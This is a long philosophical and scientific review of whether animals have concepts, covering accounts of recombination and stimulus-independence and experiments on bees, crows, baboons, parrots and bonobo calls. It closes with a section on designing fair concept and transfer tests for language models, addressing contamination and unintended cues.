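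The objection about fixed wiring is harder to answer. A bee that reads a dance may be doing something like filling in a form with two blanks, one for distance and one for direction. Any distance can be combined with any direction, so within this small set of combinations the bee would satisfy even Evans's strong version. But the form can only give the location of something useful, and the bee fills it in only when another bee dances.

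### Camp's argument for stimulus-independence

Camp's answer, in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), is that recombination matters but is not enough. She argues for this in several steps.

1. To decide what a concept is, we should ask what concepts do for a thinker. Part of the answer is that they recombine, which is how a limited stock of them can yield a great many thoughts.
2. Recombination can't be the whole answer. On an abacus, any digit can appear on any rod, so an abacus with ten rods can show ten billion numbers. But an abacus doesn't think, and it shows a number only when somebody moves the beads. The representations have to play a part in a creature's own cognition.
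3. Even a creature whose own representations recombine might be a "passive reactor". Such a creature can think that a is F only when something around it more or less directly indicates that a is F, or when the thought answers to a present need such as hunger.
4. Such a creature can't decide for itself what to think about, and can't consider a situation that nothing has prompted. Camp therefore adds a second condition, stimulus-independence, which is the ability to use a representation when the thing it represents isn't prompting it.
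5. Concepts, then, are representational abilities that a creature can recombine systematically, on its own initiative and independently of present stimuli.

Camp argues against two familiar positions. Many cognitive scientists hold the minimal view that having concepts takes only systematic recombination. Camp thinks this view leaves out the active side of thinking, since a creature that only reacts passively would qualify. Davidson and others think that having concepts requires language. Language does free people from their surroundings, since someone in a desert can talk about snow. But Camp thinks some animals have a measure of the same freedom without language, because they can work out how to reach a goal.

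Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, explains how this works, following Camp's later account with Eli Shupe. Suppose a chimpanzee wants termites that are underground some distance away, and it has no stick. To plan, it has to represent itself as having a stick, though it doesn't have one yet, nothing in view indicates that it does, and a stick is useful to it only for getting termites. It must also keep this representation separate from its representation of how things are, or it would act as if it already had the stick. Camp and Shupe consider the evidence for such reasoning in rodents, primates and birds of the crow family substantial, though not beyond dispute.

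It isn't obvious when a thought is free of a stimulus, which is a difficulty for Camp. The chimpanzee may set off for the termites because it is hungry, or because it has just passed a tree it usually passes on the way. Even if something triggered every thought a creature had, the creature might still choose what to do with each one. Camp's condition is most useful for clear cases, such as the difference between planning a trip and reacting to a predator overhead.

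### Whether having a concept requires being able to use it freely

Jake Quilty-Dunn thinks that Camp has mistaken evidence of concepts for what it is to have them. Camp shares the view that having a concept means being able to do certain things with it, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called concept pragmatism. In *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, Quilty-Dunn (2020) contrasts this with representationalism, the view that a concept is a symbol in the mind and that abilities such as drawing inferences result from what the mind does with its symbols. If having the symbols explains the abilities, it would be circular to define having a concept in terms of those abilities.

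He supports this with two imaginary cases. In one, a person has the concept of a horse smaller than the largest Clydesdale on Earth, but he runs out of working memory whenever he tries to use it in a longer thought, such as one about the racehorse Seabiscuit's second-youngest offspring. It seems natural to say that he has the concept but too little memory to use it in such thoughts. In the other case, a creature uses a representation to identify things it can see but lacks the working memory to keep the representation active when they are gone. A memory chip in its brain would let it think about them in their absence. Quilty-Dunn argues that the chip would add memory, not a concept, so the creature had the concept all along. He goes as far as to say that having a concept is just storing a symbol, even one that the creature can never retrieve.

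The chip case is less decisive than it looks, because Camp could say that the creature acquired a concept when its old representation became able to do a new job. To rule this out, Quilty-Dunn needs evidence that the representation was already of the right type, and he looks for it in perception. Adults following moving objects can lose track of an object's colour but not its orientation. They can also lose track of both and still follow the object. This suggests that one part of the representation stands for the object and other parts for its properties, much as a sentence has a subject and a predicate. A picture isn't divided this way, because the part that shows a fish also shows its colour.

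Quilty-Dunn finds traces of the same system in infants and animals. In one experiment, six-month-old infants watched two objects go behind screens. When the screens came up, the infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, if the object hidden second had changed shape, but not if the object hidden first had. Infants of about this age keep track of how many objects are behind screens, so he infers that they remembered the first object but forgot its shape. Guppies can distinguish a group of three from a group of four, but not six from eight. People seem to recognize small numbers at a glance with the representations they use to track objects, so guppies may have such representations too.

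Quilty-Dunn concedes that this kind of evidence isn't proof, and a guppy's limits with numbers fall far short of showing that its thoughts have subjects and predicates. His main point is that a creature may fail to use a representation freely because it is short of memory, so failure is weaker evidence against a concept than success is for one. That point doesn't depend on guppies, or on the idea of a concept that can never be retrieved.

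### Four kinds of recombination

Danón agrees with Camp that having a concept involves abilities, but thinks these abilities come in degrees, so a creature can have a concept in a weak sense without any stimulus-independence. She makes the same point in reply to Quilty-Dunn, who treats the pragmatist's conditions as all-or-nothing. She also divides Camp's two types of thinker into four. Camp calls passive reactors "causal-counterfactual recombinators" because they would think a thought if the right stimulus caused it. Danón contrasts them with spontaneous recombinators.

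| Kind | When the creature can think that a is F | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow causal-counterfactual | Only when it perceives signs that a is F here and now | Shorebirds judging the danger from a predator |
| Broad causal-counterfactual | Also when a present sign indicates that a was F, will be F, or is F somewhere else | Honeybees following a dance |
| Lean spontaneous | Without any such sign, but only if it has learned, or represents innately, that a is F | Chimpanzees bringing tools to a termite nest |
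| Robust spontaneous | Even if it has never come across a being F | A crow bending a wire into a hook |

The shorebirds are American avocets and black-necked stilts. Birds with eggs responded more aggressively to gulls, which eat eggs, than birds with chicks did. Birds with chicks responded more aggressively to herons, which eat chicks. Birds that had lost their nests or young did not respond to predators. Danón suggests that a parent may represent a gull as dangerous to eggs and only mildly dangerous to itself, but she claims only that the behaviour is consistent with this. Two inherited rules, "with eggs, attack gulls" and "with chicks, attack herons", would produce much the same behaviour without any recombination.

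Hens are another example of the broad kind. A cockerel calls when he finds food, and calls faster for better food. Hens are more likely to approach when his calls indicate food he prefers, even if they can't see it. Like the bees, they respond to a fact about another place, but only because another animal has signalled it.

Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, bring their tools to termite nests. They puncture the ground with one stick and fish for termites through the hole with another. Danón counts this as lean because they have often done it before. She says the same of an experiment in which great apes watched someone hide a grape and some frozen juice, which they preferred to the grape. The apes went for the juice after five minutes, but for the grape after an hour, because the juice had melted by then. Seeing the hiding places could remind them of the food,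 but they couldn't see that the juice had melted. A rule such as "after a long wait, take the grape" would also explain the choices, if the apes had been able to learn it.

In one experiment, a male took the only hooked wire from a New Caledonian crow named Betty. She failed to lift a small bucket of food out of a pipe with the remaining straight wire, then bent it into a hook and succeeded. She did the same on most later trials. Her species makes hooks from plant material in the wild, so the idea of a hook may not have been new to her, but she had apparently never bent wire. Rooks are a better example in this respect, because they don't use tools in the wild, yet all four tested made hooks. Only three of thirteen Goffin's cockatoos solved a similar problem, one of them without any preparatory steps.

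Danón calls the evidence for robust recombination controversial. It is hard to know everything a captive bird has handled, and a bird that has already met something similar belongs in the lean category. Her scheme classifies what an animal does in a particular situation, not the animal or its species. A chimpanzee might recombine freely when it needs a tool, but only in response to a call when it hears another chimpanzee.

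### Concepts that come in small networks

Camp and Danón ask how freely a representation combines with others. Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, also ask what a representation has to connect with. A reader's summary on a blog, *Neween, Albert & Bartels, Andreas* (2007), lists their four conditions for having a perceptual concept such as red:

1. The creature has a stable representation of red across a range of objects.
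2. It can represent other properties of the same object as well, such as its shape.
3. It can pick out the colour even when nothing about the object makes the colour stand out.
4. It has a minimal network of concepts in which red has its proper place. Red should belong with the colours, and not with signals to stop or signs of danger.

An animal that freezes whenever it sees red may distinguish red well, but its representation of red is grouped with danger, so it fails the last condition. Newen and Bartels's best example of an animal that meets all four conditions is Alex, an African grey parrot. In *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)* (1987), Pepperberg showed Alex pairs of objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" He answered "color", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for material.

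Suppose Alex saw a red wooden square and a red wooden triangle. "Color" would be a right answer when he was asked what was the same, and "shape" when he was asked what was different. The objects would be the same both times, so he would have to attend to the property that the question called for. He would also have to treat red as a colour and square as a shape, which is what the network requires.

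Newen and Bartels deliberately keep the network small, requiring only a few connections, which an animal could plausibly have and an experimenter could test. Davidson, by contrast, argued that a dog can't believe that a squirrel is up a tree unless it has endless other beliefs about squirrels and trees, most of them true. Even so, it's not clear why a creature should need a representation of colour in general, as Newen and Bartels require. An animal might recognize red, green and yellow on any object, use each in planning, and never group them together. It would have three concepts on Camp's account but none on Newen and Bartels's. Alex is also an awkward example because the English words he had learned for colours and shapes may have helped him form the groups. To test a wordless animal, an experimenter could use one signal for "match by colour" and another for "match by shape", and then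 change the colours and shapes.

Newen has since asked for more than these abilities. Marchi and Newen (2024), in *Concepts are specifically structured and handled mental files*, say that having a concept requires recognizing a property or sorting things by it, but that this isn't enough, because otherwise many simple and inflexible systems would have concepts. They give the example of a young child who has generalized from the colour and texture of a toy car. The child doesn't have the concept of a car until it can also tell cars from toy dogs and puppets while allowing cars to differ in colour and texture.

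### Applying the strict standard to people

On the strictest reading of Evans, a thinker must actually be able to think every combination of the concepts he has. People can't do this, because nobody can hold in mind a thought that uses forty concepts at once, and injury, drugs or illness can stop someone from having thoughts that were easy the day before.

Defenders of the constraint reply that it requires only the "conceptual resources" for a thought, and that someone can have these and still be unable to think it for a reason unrelated to their concepts. Christopher Peacocke allowed for obstacles "at the level of hardware". The reply is fair, but Quilty-Dunn points out that such an obstacle could be a normal feature of a species. If a person who fails for lack of memory still meets the constraint, then a honeybee that fails because its mental modules are separate may meet it too. If the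 strict reading makes no allowance for such obstacles, it excludes people.

The pattern of failure is more informative. When people can't think a thought, it is usually because the thought is too long or because they are tired or ill, and writing the thought down or getting some sleep often helps. The particular concepts in a short thought are rarely the problem. It would be very strange if someone could think that Harry is happy and that John is sad, but could never think that Harry is sad. If Carruthers is right about modules, a bee could have gaps of this kind.

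A usable threshold should therefore require less than Evans's strong version and more than Carruthers's weak one. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, argue that a mental state can be more or less like a belief, depending on how readily it combines with other states and how many different actions it can guide. One person who believes the sun is shining may go to the beach for a tan, while another stays home for fear of skin cancer. Their contrasting example is the piping plover, a bird that lures predators away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing. Plovers can learn which people are harmless, but when there is a nest nearby, their only response to a predator on foot is the broken-wing display.

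Suppose an experimenter uses four foods and four hiding places, which make 16 combinations. She teaches an animal eight of them, with each food and each place occurring twice, and tests it on the other eight. As with pairs of pictures, memorizing whole combinations would not help the animal with the new ones. A few mistakes after a long delay would count little against its having the concepts, but always failing with one particular food in one particular place would count more.

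The experimenter should then check that the animal uses one representation of each food throughout. If it learns in one place that a food has gone bad, it should avoid that food in the other places. This would answer the objection about the bee's two capacities for yellow. Finally, she should test whether the animal can use the same representation in a different way, such as to choose the right tool for a food that is out of sight, because an animal that only fills in two blanks would pass the earlier tests. An animal that did all this would have a concept of the food in a sense that most of these writers could accept. If it did so only when something reminded it of the food, it would be better to record that as a limit, using Danón's categories, than to deny that the animal has the concept.

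By this standard, the plover's behaviour is no evidence that it has a concept of a predator, however well it learns who is dangerous. Honeybees do better because they use the location of the nectar both to fly out and to fly home, and according to Aguilera Dreyse they are less likely to set out if the dance indicates a distant source. The most useful new evidence would show that something a bee learns about a place or a colour in one task changes what it does in another.

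## Testing recombination in animals

A test of recombination needs a combination that is new to the animal but made of parts it already knows. The cleanest way to get one is to withhold some pairings from training, as in the example of the foods and hiding places. The best-known animal experiments all depart from this design in some way, which limits what we can conclude from them.

### Withholding some of the pairings

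Suppose the elements are four colours and four shapes, which make 16 pairings. The experimenter chooses an arbitrary sign for each colour and each shape, such as a wavy line for red and a row of dots for square, so that the animal can't succeed by matching looks. Every trial has three steps:

1. The screen shows one colour sign and one shape sign, for example those for red and square.
2. Four objects appear. One has the right colour and the right shape, one has only the right colour, one has only the right shape, and one has neither.
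3. The animal touches an object. During training, it gets food only for touching the one with both.

The experimenter trains 12 pairings and withholds four:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | withheld | trained | trained | trained |
| Green | trained | withheld | trained | trained |
| Blue | trained | trained | withheld | trained |
| Yellow | trained | trained | trained | withheld |

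Each colour and each shape occurs in three trained pairings, so the animal has practised with all eight signs before the test. Red squares can appear among the wrong choices during training, so that they aren't new to the animal later. But the sign for red and the sign for square never appear together in training. In the test, either every choice brings food or none does.

An animal that touches objects at random will be right on a quarter of the test trials, and one that has memorized twelve whole answers should do no better. But an animal that has learned only the colour signs can narrow the choice to two objects and be right half the time, so a score of 50 per cent is a failure even though it is twice the chance level.

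The first presentations of the withheld pairings give only four trials per animal. An animal that guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four right, but one that uses only the colour signs has a 1 in 16 chance. The experimenter therefore needs several animals and should look at their errors. If an animal's wrong choices nearly always have the right colour, it is ignoring the shape signs.

### Adding two learned responses

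An animal could get every withheld pairing right just by adding response strengths. Suppose each sign strengthens the response to certain objects, as features did in the model of the pigeons. The sign for red adds 1 to the response to every red object, and the sign for square adds 1 to the response to every square one.

| Object | Added by the sign for red | Added by the sign for square | Total |
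|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green square | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the animal touches the object with the highest total, it will choose the red square, and the same rule gives the right answer for the other three withheld pairings. It learned the two links separately and never needed to think that something is both red and square.

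Passing in this way still shows that the animal hasn't just memorized twelve answers. It also resembles how people combine words. Linguists call an expression compositional if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. They call "blond dancer" trivially compositional because each word adds its own condition. "Bad dancer" isn't trivially compositional, because it usually means someone who dances badly, not a bad person who also dances.

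To rule out adding, the experimenter needs a sign that changes the effect of another sign, as a sign for "not" does. Suppose an animal has learned to choose object A when it sees cue A, and object B when it sees cue B. The experimenter then surrounds the cue with crosses, and the right answers swap. The crosses must now shift the animal's choice towards B when the cue is A, and towards A when the cue is B. If they only added a fixed amount to its preference for each object, they would shift its choice the same way both times. An animal that learns the task is therefore not adding, but it may have memorized each cue with crosses as a separate picture. To check this, the experimenter can withhold the crosses from one familiar cue until the test.

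### Baboons and a sign for "not"

In *Evidence for compositionality in baboons (Papio papio)* (2022), Dautriche, Buccola and colleagues taught captive baboons such a sign. The baboons lived in a group in France and could visit touch screens whenever they liked.

In their first experiment, 24 baboons saw a cue, such as a yellow circle, that indicated which objects brought food. In one condition, the yellow circle meant that the yellow objects brought food. In another, it meant that the objects that were not yellow did. In a third, the link was arbitrary, and the yellow circle meant that both objects of a certain shape did. The baboons needed on average 17 blocks of 16 trials to learn the first kind of link, 53 to learn the negative kind and 87 to learn the arbitrary kind. They learned the negative links faster than the arbitrary ones even though they at first tended to choose whatever resembled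 the cue. But each set of objects had only two colours, so "not yellow" was the same as "purple", and the yellow cue may simply have drawn the baboons' attention to colour.

Six baboons completed the second experiment, which used three objects and a separate sign for negation. They first learned to choose the object identical to the cue, such as a blue U. The experimenters then put four white crosses around the cue on some trials, and on those trials the baboons had to choose any object except the one in the cue. Next, the baboons saw a new shape, with and without crosses, under the same rule. They then went through the same stages with colours, except that in the last stage the experimenters reversed the rule for the new colour, so the baboons had to choose the matching object when there were crosses and avoid it when there were none.

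The baboons needed 72 blocks on average for the new shape and 226 for the new colour with the reversed rule. Three had not learned the reversed rule by the limit of 4,000 trials. Dautriche and colleagues conclude that the baboons had learned what the crosses do to a cue, and that this helped them with the new shape and misled them with the new colour.

The elements here were the cue and the crosses, and the new shape with crosses was a new combination. Everything the baboons needed was on the screen, so the experiment doesn't test stimulus-independence. It doesn't test immediate understanding either. The 72 blocks contained 1,152 trials, with food for right answers throughout, and early in that stage the baboons still tended to choose the object that resembled the cue, whether or not there were crosses. Dautriche and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that baboons understand a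 new cue with crosses at once, but point out that the attraction to similar objects could hide such understanding.

They also consider a simpler explanation of the difference in speed, which is that the crosses may have helped a baboon notice when its habit of choosing the similar object was wrong. In the reversed stage, the cue that called for a different object had no crosses, so nothing marked the trials on which the habit failed. The experimenters think this explanation unlikely because the baboons remained accurate with the cues they already knew.

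Another difficulty is that all six baboons saw the shapes first and the colours second. A second group was supposed to do the reverse, but a technical error spoiled its training. Dautriche and colleagues reply that the colours were no harder, since learning the crosses took 67 blocks with colours and 81 with shapes. But these figures weaken their own conclusion a little, because baboons that had already learned from the shapes what the crosses mean might be expected to need far fewer blocks with the colours, unless colour is harder to use.

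Two members of the team, Isabelle Dautriche and Joël Fagot, took part in a stricter study, *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization* (Reboul, Claidière and colleagues, 2025). In it, 23 baboons saw coloured letters and numbers as samples. They had to choose the object with the same shape if there was a bar above the sample, or the same colour if there were small pentagons around it. Training began with two colours and two shapes, and the experimenters added one of each whenever a baboon was right on at least 66 per cent of trials. Fifteen baboons passed the first phase, six passed the fourth, and only one, Feya, passed the eighth.

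The baboons were choosing whatever was new, which at first looked like generalization. When new items first appeared, they were right on 62 per cent of trials with the new colour and 71 per cent with the new shape, where guessing would give 50. An experimenter who looked only at those trials would have concluded that they had learned the rule. But their scores on the old colours and shapes fell from 66 per cent to about 50. Over the whole experiment, when they had to match an old item by colour, they were right on 61 per cent of trials if the wrong choice was also old, and on 28 per cent if it contained something new.

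Simpler versions of the task did not help. In one, baboons had to match objects by colour, or by shape when a sign was present, and 11 of 22 learned to do so. When they were given 64 new objects, with food for every choice, they matched by colour whether or not the sign was present. In another, the training objects differed only in colour, and the baboons performed at chance with new objects. They succeeded only when the experimenters measured how quickly the animals learned a new set of objects, as in the 2022 study. The five baboons that kept the old rule learned the new set within 90 blocks, but none of the seven given a reversed rule did.

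Reboul and colleagues infer that faster relearning is not a reliable sign that an animal can generalize. They offer four explanations for the baboons' results and can't choose between them. Novelty and resemblance may have distracted the baboons, or they may have needed more training. They may have memorized each combination of cue and sample. Or generalizing may require an explicit grasp of a rule, while relearning does not.

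If pairings were withheld from training instead, novelty wouldn't distract the animal, because it would already have seen each colour and shape. The test would also be easier, since the animal wouldn't have to extend a rule to unfamiliar items. These baboons' failure therefore doesn't show how they would do with new pairings of familiar colours, shapes and signs.

### Rank and family among wild baboons

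A well-known experiment in Botswana may show, as its designers think, that wild baboons recombine what they know about each other. Female baboons belong to families of related females, and each family as a whole ranks above or below the others. *Hierarchical classification by rank and kinship in baboons* (Bergman, Beehner and colleagues, 2003) tested whether females know both who outranks whom and who belongs to which family. The researchers played recordings of quarrels between members of the listener's group, arranged so that a higher-ranking female seemed to submit to a lower-ranking one.

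The listeners reacted more strongly when the two callers came from different families than when they came from the same one. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who's Who on the Savannah* explains that this would make sense because a rank exchange between sisters affects only their own family, whereas when two females from different families exchange ranks, all their female relatives change places too.

The experimenters combined the callers' identities with the roles of winner and loser to make recordings of quarrels that the listening baboon had probably never heard. But the recording supplied the combination, and the baboon only had to find it surprising. In Danón's terms, this is narrow recombination, the kind prompted by a present stimulus.

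A baboon might also have learned, for each pair of females, which one gives way. A group of 20 females has 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and baboons can memorize thousands of links between pictures and responses, so they could memorize this many pairs. This would explain surprise at any reversal. To explain the stronger reaction to reversals between families, we must also assume that the baboons group the females by family, or that such reversals are rarer and therefore more surprising.

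Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who ran the research with Bergman and Jacinta Beehner, argued more broadly that baboons have a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine as words do. They connect this with the view of several linguists that our ancestors had structured thoughts first and later attached sounds to them. Elisabeth Camp criticized Cheney and Seyfarth's argument in "A language of baboon thought?", a chapter in a collection edited by Lurz (2009), objecting that theorists tend to assume thoughts must be like either pictures or sentences, and so neglect other forms.

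A chart is one such form. A baboon might represent its group as something like a family tree, with higher-ranking families on higher branches. It could then register that a particular reversal would move two whole branches, without using anything like a sentence. The elements of such a chart can also be recombined, because any female can occupy any place on it, but the chart can represent only rank and kinship. The experiment doesn't show whether a baboon could use its representation of a particular female in a thought about something else, such as food.

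### Alex and the problem of taught words

Alex, the parrot who could name what was the same or different about two objects, trained only with objects that were red, green or blue, triangular or square, and made of wood or rawhide. He watched one person question another about them, and sometimes took a turn himself. Pepperberg then tested him from February 1984 to April 1986, typically asking one to four questions a week about sameness or difference. She mixed these with other questions so that he couldn't settle into a routine.

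People who had not trained Alex on the task asked the questions. The principal trainer sat in a corner with her back to him and repeated aloud what she heard, without knowing which objects he was looking at. On first attempts, Alex answered correctly for 69 of 99 pairs of fairly familiar objects and 79 of 96 pairs that included unfamiliar colours, shapes, materials or whole objects. By guessing among his three answers, he would have been right a third of the time on average. Pepperberg suggests that he did better with new things because he was rewarded with the objects themselves, and new ones were more interesting to chew.

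To check that Alex was listening to the question, the testers sometimes asked about pairs with two right answers. If they showed him a yellow wooden triangle and a blue one and asked "What's same?", he could say "shape" or "mah-mah" (material). A bird that ignored the question and named whatever stood out would say "color". Alex was right on 49 of 55 such trials (89%), compared with the two thirds expected from guessing.

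Alex was tested on new objects, but with pairings of question and answer that he already knew. His training had covered both questions and all three answers, which make six possible pairings. To test recombination, the trainers could have withheld one pairing from training, such as "What's different?" with "mah-mah" as the answer. Pepperberg's result is better evidence that Alex had the relational concepts same and different, and could apply them to one property at a time, than that he could combine them with something new.

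Alex had also named the colour or shape of objects whose combination of colour and shape was new to him, such as green wooden "footballs". But he could name the colour while ignoring the shape, so the new combination didn't make the task harder. When Pepperberg wrote, he was beginning to answer questions about a collection of objects, such as "What's the color of the metal key?" To answer, he has to find an object by its material and kind, then report another property.

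The question and the objects in front of him prompted his answers, but he also made requests. He asked for things with "I want" and a label, and about three quarters of the time he did want what he had named. If someone offered him something else, he usually said "no" and asked again. So he was not simply naming what a person held out to him, though the thing he wanted may have been in view.

Alex had spent more than six years in a project that taught him words before the same/different tests began. Pepperberg says we can't tell whether his abilities result from this training. She doubts that he needed labels, because he did as well with objects whose colours or materials he couldn't name, and because one study found that young children judge things same or different slightly more easily than they label them. But he had to answer with a category (colour, shape or material), and having words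 for these categories may have helped him to form them.

Alex's success therefore shows what a parrot can do after years of learning words, but not whether a parrot could do the same without them. It also isn't clear that he had a language. He had about 80 labels and a few phrases with a blank to fill. Pepperberg (1988), in *Comprehension of “absence” by an African Grey parrot*, reports that he later learned to say "none" when two objects had nothing in common or did not differ at all. Pepperberg describes his use of English as a code far simpler than human language.

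The same complication applies to Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up with people and learned to understand some spoken English. According to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, he could distinguish "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil". An animal that added up its responses to each word would respond to both sentences the same way, so Kanzi must have used word order. He seems to have struggled with more complex grammar.

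### Pairs of calls

Wild bonobos often make two calls in quick succession. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) claimed in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* that some of these pairs combine meanings the way "bad dancer" does. Mélissa Berthet recorded 400 hours of sound in the Democratic Republic of Congo and, according to Zimmer (2025), filled in a 336-item checklist for every call, covering what was happening and what the caller was doing. She also noted what the caller and its audience started, continued or stopped doing over the next two minutes.

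The team treated a call's meaning as the circumstances that go with it. They placed all the calls on a mathematical map, with calls that occur in similar circumstances close together. They then looked for pairs that met three conditions, which Berthet sets out in ScienceAlert's *Bonobo communication reveals a stunning kinship to human speech*: the two calls differ in meaning, the pair means something different from either call alone, and the pair's meaning derives from both calls. Four pairs qualified, and in three of them one call seemed to modify the other. In one pair, a hoot that attracts attention comes before a hoot of excitement, and together they seem to mean something like "Pay attention to me because I am in distress."

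One sceptic told Scientific American that finding nothing in the same work on bacteria would challenge his view. Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, ran a harsher check that used no organism. They replaced the checklist answers with random ones and repeated the analysis 10,000 times. The analysis found at least one significant result in 34.5 per cent of the runs, when about 5 per cent would be acceptable. When they also preserved the gaps in the original data, the figure rose to 84.3 per cent.

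These percentages show that the method's significance tests are unreliable. They don't give the chance of obtaining the whole original finding by luck, because one significant comparison is easier to get than four pairs that each meet three conditions. Wartel and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the real calls 10,000 times. In about 26 per cent of the shuffles, the types of call were at least as distinct as in the real data.

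The shuffling test covers single calls as well as pairs. It is hard to believe that bonobos make all their calls in the same circumstances, so the test may mostly show that the data, with 5 to 18 recordings per pair, are too noisy for this purpose. Either way, the claim about bonobos now has little statistical support, though nobody has shown it to be false.

Even with better statistics, an animal could still be storing a pair of calls as a single signal with its own meaning, as Klinedinst (2025) points out in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*. That meaning might be related to the parts only because the pair began as two separate calls. English speakers say "goodbye", which comes from "God be with you", without thinking of God. Klinedinst also notes that the four bonobo pairs don't follow any general rule, so learning how one works wouldn't help a listener with another.

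A new pair would be a better test for the same reason that a withheld pairing is. Someone who knows "bad dancer" and "mopper" will understand "bad mopper" the first time they hear it. The bonobos already used all the pairs in the study, so it could not include such a test.

Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues tested recombination in Japanese tits. These birds give an alert call, ABC, followed by a recruiting call, D, and birds that hear the two together gather to harass a predator. The researchers replaced D with the recruiting call of the willow tit, a species that lives alongside Japanese tits. The Japanese tits responded to this artificial pair much as they did to their own.

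The conclusion that the birds understood a new combination assumes that they had learned the willow tit's call. But European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of black-capped chickadees, a species they have never lived with, so the Japanese tits may have responded to some sound that the mobbing calls of different species share. Klinedinst suggests playing the artificial pair to Japanese tits that have never lived with willow tits. If those birds don't respond, learning is the better explanation.

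Even then, adding the two calls together might be enough to explain the response. A bird that hears an alarm call and a recruiting call from the same place has reason to come prepared for danger, even if it has no rule for combining them. The same question applies to playback experiments with chimpanzees. According to Zimmer, chimpanzees looked towards a loudspeaker for almost a minute when it played an alarm call followed by a recruiting call, but for only a few seconds when it played either call alone.

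The calls are direct evidence of communication but only indirect evidence of thought. If a caller has stored a pair of calls as a single signal, it can use the pair without combining any thoughts. If a listener works out a pair's meaning by adding the meanings of the two calls, the caller need not have combined anything. Because Berthet and colleagues define a call's meaning by its circumstances, their method can't show whether a bonobo ever thinks of distress when nothing distressing is happening. Simple calls also don't show that an animal's thoughts are simple. Dautriche and colleagues suggest that baboons may have combinatorial abilities that never appear in their calls.

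## What must change when the tests are given to language models

A tester can't ask a bonobo what it means by a hoot, but can ask a language model what a tree is. However, the model's training text may have included the question and its answer, or even the journal article that describes the test and the mistakes animals make in it.

When testing an animal, the main worry is that it is responding to a simpler cue. The standard cautionary example is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found the cue in 1907. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. He stopped tapping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression,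 which he could detect even when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

Neural networks also rely on unintended cues. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) gives the example of programs that sometimes recognize objects in photographs more accurately than people do, but fail when someone alters the photographs in ways people can't see. These programs rely mostly on textures and patterns. For language models, *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features predict answers on benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models.

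Language models raise the additional problem of contamination, which means that the test questions or similar material appeared in the training text. Mitchell distinguishes this from what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which a model works out an answer from similar questions and answers without having the general ability being tested. For example, a model whose training text contained no question about a dummy carburettor may still have been trained on the published question about a dummy distributor.

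Some successes still count as evidence despite contamination. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a survey of the philosophical debates, points out that models memorize some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity to do so and also produce text that appears nowhere in the training material. Millière and Buckner take more seriously the sceptical view that models succeed on questions close to their training examples and become unreliable further away. A fair test therefore has to use questions far enough from those examples.

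| Source of error | In an animal | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| A simpler cue | A colour or shape that has gone together with food | Words, or an order of options, that tend to go with right answers |
| Earlier exposure | The same pictures in training | The question, a close variant or a report of the experiment in the training text |
| Help from the tester | A change of expression or posture | A leading question, such as "Are you sure?" |
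| Learning during the test | Food for right answers | Corrections or examples earlier in the same conversation |
| Chance variation | Hunger, tiredness, distraction | Random choice among likely continuations |
| Failure despite having the concept | Attraction to novelty, too little practice, a poorly suited sense | An awkward format, too little room to work out the answer, one unlucky wording |

### Fair tests of sorting and transfer

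A tester can give a model instructions or a few labelled examples in the prompt instead of rewarding right answers. An invented category is more informative than a familiar one like trees, because the model can draw on what people have written about trees. Suppose a "norp" is a container that can't be closed again once it has been opened. A tin of soup and a paper sachet of sugar are norps, but a jam jar and a thermos flask are not. Norps don't share a material, a shape or a place in the kitchen, and the training text contains no lists of them. In a harder version, the tester gives only the labelled examples, and the model has to find the rule.

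The tester should ask the model to define a category and also check whether it can use it. For instance, the tester could say that someone wants half of a container's contents now and half tomorrow, and ask which containers will cause a problem. A right answer may also rest on the wrong rule. Mitchell's group gave models and people simple puzzles with coloured grids, each built around a concept such as inside and outside, and asked for the rule as well as the solution. When the solution was right, the models' stated rule was the intended one about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. Even a good explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that when models write out intermediate steps before answering, the validity of those steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right.

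The items in a transfer test must be new to the model, and few outsiders know exactly what its training text contained. Testers can write items after the training text's cutoff date, but later models may train on those items once the testers publish them. François Chollet, who designed the grid puzzles from which Mitchell's group developed theirs, therefore published 800 of his 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 private. Writing items after the cutoff is still not enough, because a new item can closely resemble many old ones.

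Changing a familiar rule deals with this better. Mitchell and Martha Lewis used puzzles such as this one: if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to? The usual answer is *pqrt*, because the last letter moves on by one. They then changed the alphabet. If *m* and *t* trade places, *m* comes straight after *s* and the right answer is *pqrm*. A model that still gives *pqrt* is probably repeating the familiar pattern. People did about as well with altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the GPT models that Mitchell and Lewis tested did much worse. A tester can first ask which letter follows *s*, to find out whether a model has misunderstood the new alphabet or can't apply the idea of "the next letter" to it.

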